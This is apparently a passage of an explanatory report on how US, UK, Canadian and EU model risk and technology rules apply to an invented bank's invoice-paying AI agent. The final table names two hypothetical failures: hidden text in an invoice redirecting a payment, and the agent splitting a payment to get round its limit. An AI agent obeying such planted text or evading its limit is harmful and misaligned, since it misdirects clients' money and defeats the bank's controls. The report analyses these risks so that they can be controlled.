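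Technology risk rules mostly address outages and intrusions. Model risk rules treat a wrong answer as a failure even if the system runs perfectly, and the payments agent failed in this way 90 times.

### The six steps

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the original guidance in April 2011. Bankers know it as SR 11-7, the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The FDIC, which insures deposits, adopted it in 2017, according to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). An ordinary loan model, which estimates how likely a borrower is to default, shows how the method works:

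1. The bank defines what counts as a model. In 2011 this meant a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into estimates. The loan model counts, but a program that only adds up the borrower's debts doesn't.
2. It lists the model in an inventory, with its owner, purpose and known weaknesses.
3. It ranks the model. One that decides half the bank's lending gets more scrutiny than one that forecasts how much cash a branch needs.
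4. Staff who didn't build the model validate it. They examine its design and data, then compare its past predictions with what happened. If it gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 2 per cent chance of default, about 20 should have defaulted. If 45 did, the validators look for a fault.
5. The bank monitors the model by repeating that comparison, because borrowers and the economy change. The 2011 guidance expected a review at least once a year.
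6. It limits the model's use. If the model works badly for self-employed people, a loan officer decides their applications.

The method depends on "effective challenge", meaning criticism by objective experts who have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. A validator who can write a critical report but can't delay a launch doesn't provide effective challenge.

Misuse also counts as model risk. A loan model that is accurate for mortgages becomes a risk when someone applies it to credit cards, even if its code hasn't changed.

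### What US agencies changed in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with joint guidance that the Federal Reserve numbered SR 26-2. They also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and the OCC's handbook booklet on model risk, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

The new guidance keeps the six steps in a looser form but drops the yearly review. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* points out that the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than US$30 billion in assets, whereas the old guidance applied to every bank. Supervisors won't criticise a bank solely for departing from the new guidance.

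The biggest change for agents is that a footnote to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI. The agencies call such models "novel and rapidly evolving" and tell banks to determine the controls through their own risk management. Other AI remains in scope. A large American bank would therefore apply the guidance to a statistical model that scores card payments for fraud, but not to an agent that reads and pays invoices on its own.

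The exclusion has some justification, because validators developed their methods for models that produce a number, and a bank would waste a lot of effort applying all of them to an email assistant. Without it, examiners might also have faulted banks for failing to do things nobody knew how to do. But the footnote excludes the models whose errors are hardest to predict, and at first the agencies put nothing in place of the guidance for them. The agencies said in April that they would soon ask the industry for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, but no request appears to have come out by early December.

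Supervisors nevertheless kept looking at AI. By June, federal examiners had begun asking about it during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners, Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. Pape (2026) also reported, in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, that state attorneys general want Congress to go in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

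The agencies can still act against unsafe or unsound practices caused by poor model risk management. In August the OCC and the FDIC issued a final rule on such practices, and the OCC said it wanted supervisors to concentrate on the most significant risks (OCC (2026)). The agencies might therefore not act over ninety misdirected payments at a large bank.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a framework that covers AI agents, including those that make payments. It is for examiners reviewing banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the OCC's new name for AI following an executive order earlier in the autumn.

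The OCC (2026) framework bases the strength of controls more on the consequences of a failure and how much authority the bank has handed over than on technical sophistication. The OCC's example is a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. The April guidance sorts systems by technique and leaves simple rules out. The November approach suits the payments bank much better, because the bank's S$50,000 limit is a simple rule that determines how much damage a misreading can do.

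Examiners may still find model risk principles instructive. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to how fast the system changes, whether it gives the same answer each time, and how much it relies on a third party's model. The bank may monitor for rare events that could cause material harm as well as for average performance. The payments bank needed to monitor for rare events because its updated model performed as well as before on average.

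The framework creates no requirements, and most of its suggestions are things a bank "may" do. But it shows what an examiner is likely to ask, and large banks tend to prepare for questions they expect.

### Britain and Canada

Britain's model risk rules still cover AI. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set them out in *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), usually called SS1/23, which took effect on 17 May 2024. SS1/23 applies only to firms approved to use internal models to calculate capital (PRA, *PS6/23*, 2023), which in practice means larger banks. According to Lagan's *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*, the PRA extended it to those banks' stress-testing models in April 2026.

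Under SS1/23, a model's output can be qualitative, so a name or an account number can count as output, just as a probability does. The PRA also wants banks to consider applying parts of their model risk framework to complex rule-based systems that aren't models but affect important decisions. A bank could therefore examine an agent's language model and the fixed rules around it together. A named senior manager is accountable for the whole framework.

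In October 2025 the PRA discussed AI with 21 firms. Its slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (PRA, 2025), give the example of a firm whose policy rated every AI model at least medium for complexity, but whose inventory listed AI models as low. An examiner who read only the policy would have thought the models were more tightly controlled than they were.

In an April 2026 letter to the Chancellor, reproduced by RegAlert, Breeden and Woods of the Bank of England reported that most participants in a separate set of roundtables saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has gone further. Its *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice. In November, its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for agents that extend to technology providers and social media platforms. Bank supervisors in Asia have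 little power over such companies, although some of these companies make the agents that log in to customers' accounts.

Canada has the broadest text. *Guideline E-23*, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027 and includes AI methods in its definition of a model. Some firms asked for a narrower definition, but OSFI replied in the letter accompanying the guideline that it had kept the definition "intentionally broad".

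| Text | Applies from | Banks covered | Generative AI and agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance, SR 26-2 | April 2026 | Mostly those above US$30 billion | Excluded |
| OCC framework for examiners | November 2026 | Banks the OCC examines | The main subject, with no duties attached |
| UK SS1/23 | May 2024 | Those with approval to use internal models for capital | Covered if they fit the definition |
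| Canada's Guideline E-23 | May 2027 | All federally regulated institutions | Covered if they fit the definition, which names AI |

All four are guidance, so departing from one is not an offence. They can still apply directly to an Asian bank. OSFI's guideline covers foreign banks' branches in Canada, and the OCC's guidance is also addressed to federal branches of foreign banks.

### The payments agent under Canada's guideline

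Suppose the invented bank opens a branch in Toronto after May 2027 and uses the same agent there.

The agent takes in invoices and produces results, so it is a model. The branch puts it in an inventory that must record the model's version, the date it went live, its dependencies, its approved uses and its limitations. MAS's proposed inventory of IT assets would cover a rented model as a third-party component, but Canada's list includes more of the information the bank needs when that component changes.

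Next the branch rates the agent's risk. Autonomy is one of the factors OSFI names, so an agent that releases payments without a clerk should get a higher rating than a copy that only fills in the form. The rating determines how closely the bank reviews the agent and who has to approve it.

Model risk management adds most in the review. Under the technology rules, the testers may sit in the same department as the engineers. OSFI wants reviewers who are independent of development and who examine the model's purpose and limitations as well as its results. A reviewer who asked which invoices the agent reads worst would have a fair chance of finding the layout with two account numbers. The original project team had no reason to ask, because the average score was excellent.

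OSFI also lists events that should prompt a new review, including changes to a model's algorithms or supporting components, errors above a threshold, and new kinds of data. OSFI says monitoring should track external dependencies, such as version updates. The Toronto branch would therefore have to watch for its provider's updates, whereas MAS's texts leave it unclear whether such an update counts as a change. To detect them, the branch would need a provider that announces its updates or puts a version number in each answer.

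A model risk team would also notice a new use that the technology rules let through. Suppose an engineer connects the agent to an inbox where clients send tax demands. The change log would record only a new source of documents, and the agent's permissions would stay the same. But the agent was approved for suppliers' invoices, and a tax demand may carry a reference number that looks like an account number, so the team would want to test the agent on tax demands before it handles them.

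Shared dependence inside the bank is also easier to see. Suppose the rented model also checks identity documents and summarises loan files. Each use looks modest by itself, but one bad update would affect all three in the same week. Under the US guidance, banks consider risk in aggregate, including common data and methods that could fail together. The PRA warns that using identical AI techniques across several portfolios can justify a higher rating than each use would receive alone.

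Comparing outputs with outcomes would have been too slow, however. A loan's outcome takes months or years to become known, and a payment's takes days. In the invented case, the bank learned the outcome only when suppliers complained, so the model risk team would have heard no sooner than the payments department. The team needed a substitute for the outcome, such as a count of changed account numbers, and a good validator would have insisted on one before launch.

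### An agent has no single output

A loan model gives one number per borrower, which the bank can later check against whether the borrower repaid. An agent instead takes a series of actions. If it pays the right supplier without first checking the client's balance, a comparison of payments with outcomes would still count that as a success.

Validators could score each step. If the agent gets each of its five steps right 99.5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five go right in about 97.5 per cent of payments. Some 50 payments a day then contain a faulty step, but many of them still reach the right account, so the bank has to decide which faults matter. Validators also can't simply mark the steps against a fixed list, because the agent may take a sensible route that nobody wrote down, such as checking the balance before reading the due date.

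*The do-it-all machine* (Xiao, 2026) describes banks racing to understand the risks of multi-purpose AI. A validation covers a model in a particular use, so each new use adds work. A model that reads invoices well may draft letters badly. A bank with 40 uses for one rented model must either do 40 validations or make a difficult case for doing fewer.

A bank could validate the limits around the agent more thoroughly than the agent's judgement. Staff can test that the payment system refuses an instruction above S$50,000 and trust the result, because the system applies the limit the same way every time. They would still need to sample payments below the limit for errors.

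### A provider that won't show its work

Validators traditionally begin by asking whether a model's design makes sense for its purpose. For a loan model, they read the formula and ask why income matters more than savings. The provider of the model behind an AI agent rarely reveals its data or methods in that much detail. Even the full formula would not help much, since it consists of billions of numbers that mean little individually.

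The US agencies accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data and methods, but say their principles still apply. They also allow comparison with other models when examining a model's theory isn't practical. For the payments agent, this means running the same invoices through two or three models and investigating any invoices on which they disagree. This test is useful but can miss an invoice layout that misleads all the models.

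Banks often use software to estimate how much each input contributed to a model's answer, but these estimates are less helpful than they appear. According to the PRA's slides, common methods of this kind assume the inputs are unrelated to one another, which is seldom true of real data, and the resulting rankings are likely to mislead. That research concerned models that use tabular data. Invoices aren't tabular, so a bank should be even more wary of explanations of why the agent chose an account.

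Testing on the bank's own cases therefore becomes the main evidence. Someone trained in the older tradition may find that unsatisfying, because good results don't show why a model works. For reading invoices, where the bank can establish the right answer, this testing is probably enough to control ordinary errors, but it is far from enough to protect against a fraudster.

### Models that change between validations

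Yearly reviews rely on the model changing little between them, but the invented bank's trouble was over in three days. The PRA told firms that even six months may be too long between reviews for AI models that can recalibrate themselves. It also found that most firms' policies set no numerical limits on how often to monitor.

If each new version needed a full six-week validation and the provider released one every three months, the validators would spend almost half the year on one agent and would soon start taking shortcuts. It makes more sense to validate the agent's design, limits and monitoring thoroughly once a year, and to give each new version a short fixed test with a pass mark the validators have approved in advance.

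If staff make ten minor edits to an agent's instructions, the agent may end up behaving quite differently from the version the validators saw. The PRA suggests tracking changes that are immaterial on their own. In practice, the bank should test the current agent against the validated version as well as last week's version.

The PRA also suggests fallback models and, in extreme cases, kill switches. OSFI suggests keeping a retired model for a time as a fallback, which a bank can do with a formula it owns but not with a rented model that the provider has withdrawn. The US guidance is more useful here, because it allows a bank that must use a model before validation is complete to do so with limits on its use or closer monitoring. If the provider retired the old version at short notice, the payments bank could run the new one with a limit of S$5,000 until the validators had finished.

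### Europe's technology rulebook

Western regulators have technology risk rules as well as model risk rules, so the two approaches don't divide neatly between Asia and the West. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, sets binding technology rules for financial firms on IT risk management, testing, incident reporting and outside suppliers.

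Under DORA, a bank must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must then send a further report within 72 hours and a final one about a month later. If the bank takes more than a day to classify an incident as major, it has four hours from that decision to report it, so a slow assessment can delay the notice, as in Singapore.

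DORA's definition of a payment-related incident fits the invented case better than the triggers in Asia do. It covers unplanned events that harm payment data or payment services, whether or not IT caused them, so it doesn't require an outage or an intrusion. Banks have to report only major incidents. An incident that affects a critical service usually counts as major if it meets two of several thresholds, which include a duration of more than 24 hours and costs above €100,000. The fault lasted three days, so the bank would probably have had to report it if it had to make good 90 payments averaging more than about €1,100 each.

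DORA's supplier rules also apply whether or not renting a model counts as outsourcing, because they cover digital services that a firm receives on an ongoing basis. European supervisors oversee the most critical suppliers directly. They can inspect those companies, make recommendations and fine the ones that refuse to cooperate. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None of them mainly develops AI models, so a bank that rents a model directly from a developer gets less protection than one that uses a model through a large cloud company.

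The United States also has technology rules for banks, which must tell their regulators of a serious breach within 36 hours, according to Pape (2026), *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*. In September 2026, six months after MAS published its own proposal, US agencies asked for comments on new guidance on managing third-party risk (Federal Reserve, 2026, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*). They extended the deadline in November (Federal Reserve, 2026, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*).

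### The EU AI Act and credit scoring

The EU AI Act of 2024 applies to every industry and classifies AI by its use. It lists assessing an individual's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, but not detecting financial fraud. The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, and design it so that people can oversee it. A bank that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs. A rejected borrower in Mei Lau's position could ask the bank to explain the AI's role in the decision.

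These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, so a bank that lends in Europe should confirm the date before making plans.

Paying a company's invoices isn't on the list, so the high-risk duties don't apply to the payments agent, however much money it moves. Since August 2025, the Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models in the EU to give the businesses that build on them documentation of what the models can and can't do. This documentation won't explain why a model misreads one invoice layout, but it gives a validator a starting point.

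### Model risk ideas in Asia

Asian supervisors use model risk methods too. In 2021, Japan's Financial Services Agency issued model risk management principles for its largest banks that closely follow SR 11-7. MAS published a paper on AI model risk management in December 2024, after reviewing banks' practices, and its 2026 AI guidelines use the same steps of listing, rating and testing. The RBI proposed principles for credit models in 2024. According to GFMA (2026), the global association to which ASIFMA belongs, three government bodies in mainland China issued a policy framework in May 2026 that treats AI agents as a category separate from generative AI and includes filing, testing and recall measures for financial services.

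The difference that matters to a bank is often between its own teams. If the IT department registers an agent as software, the bank tests its uptime and security, but if the model risk team registers it, the bank tests its accuracy. If only one team hears of the provider's update, the other team's controls do nothing.

| Failure | Asian technology rules | Model risk rules | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
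| The agent stops working | Strict limits on downtime in Singapore | Contingency plans in Canada | DORA requires recovery plans and reports of major incidents |
| A provider's update makes it misread invoices | Unclear whether the update counts as a change | Canada expects banks to track updates; the US guidance excludes the agent | DORA may require a report afterwards |
| Hidden text in an invoice redirects a payment | Duties on vulnerabilities apply | Little, unless validators test for attacks | DORA's security duties apply |
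| Staff use the agent for a new kind of document | Little, if its software and access stay the same | A new use calls for a fresh review | The AI Act applies if the new use is high-risk |
| The agent splits a payment to avoid its limit | Every access check passes | Validators find it only if they examine the agent's steps | Neither law clearly covers it |
| An AI system wrongly refuses a loan | Almost nothing | Validators test accuracy and, in Canada, bias | The AI Act's high-risk duties, once they apply |
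| Many banks rent the same faulty model | Singapore's registers could show the pattern | Each bank sees only its own use | Supervisors can oversee a supplier they designate as critical |
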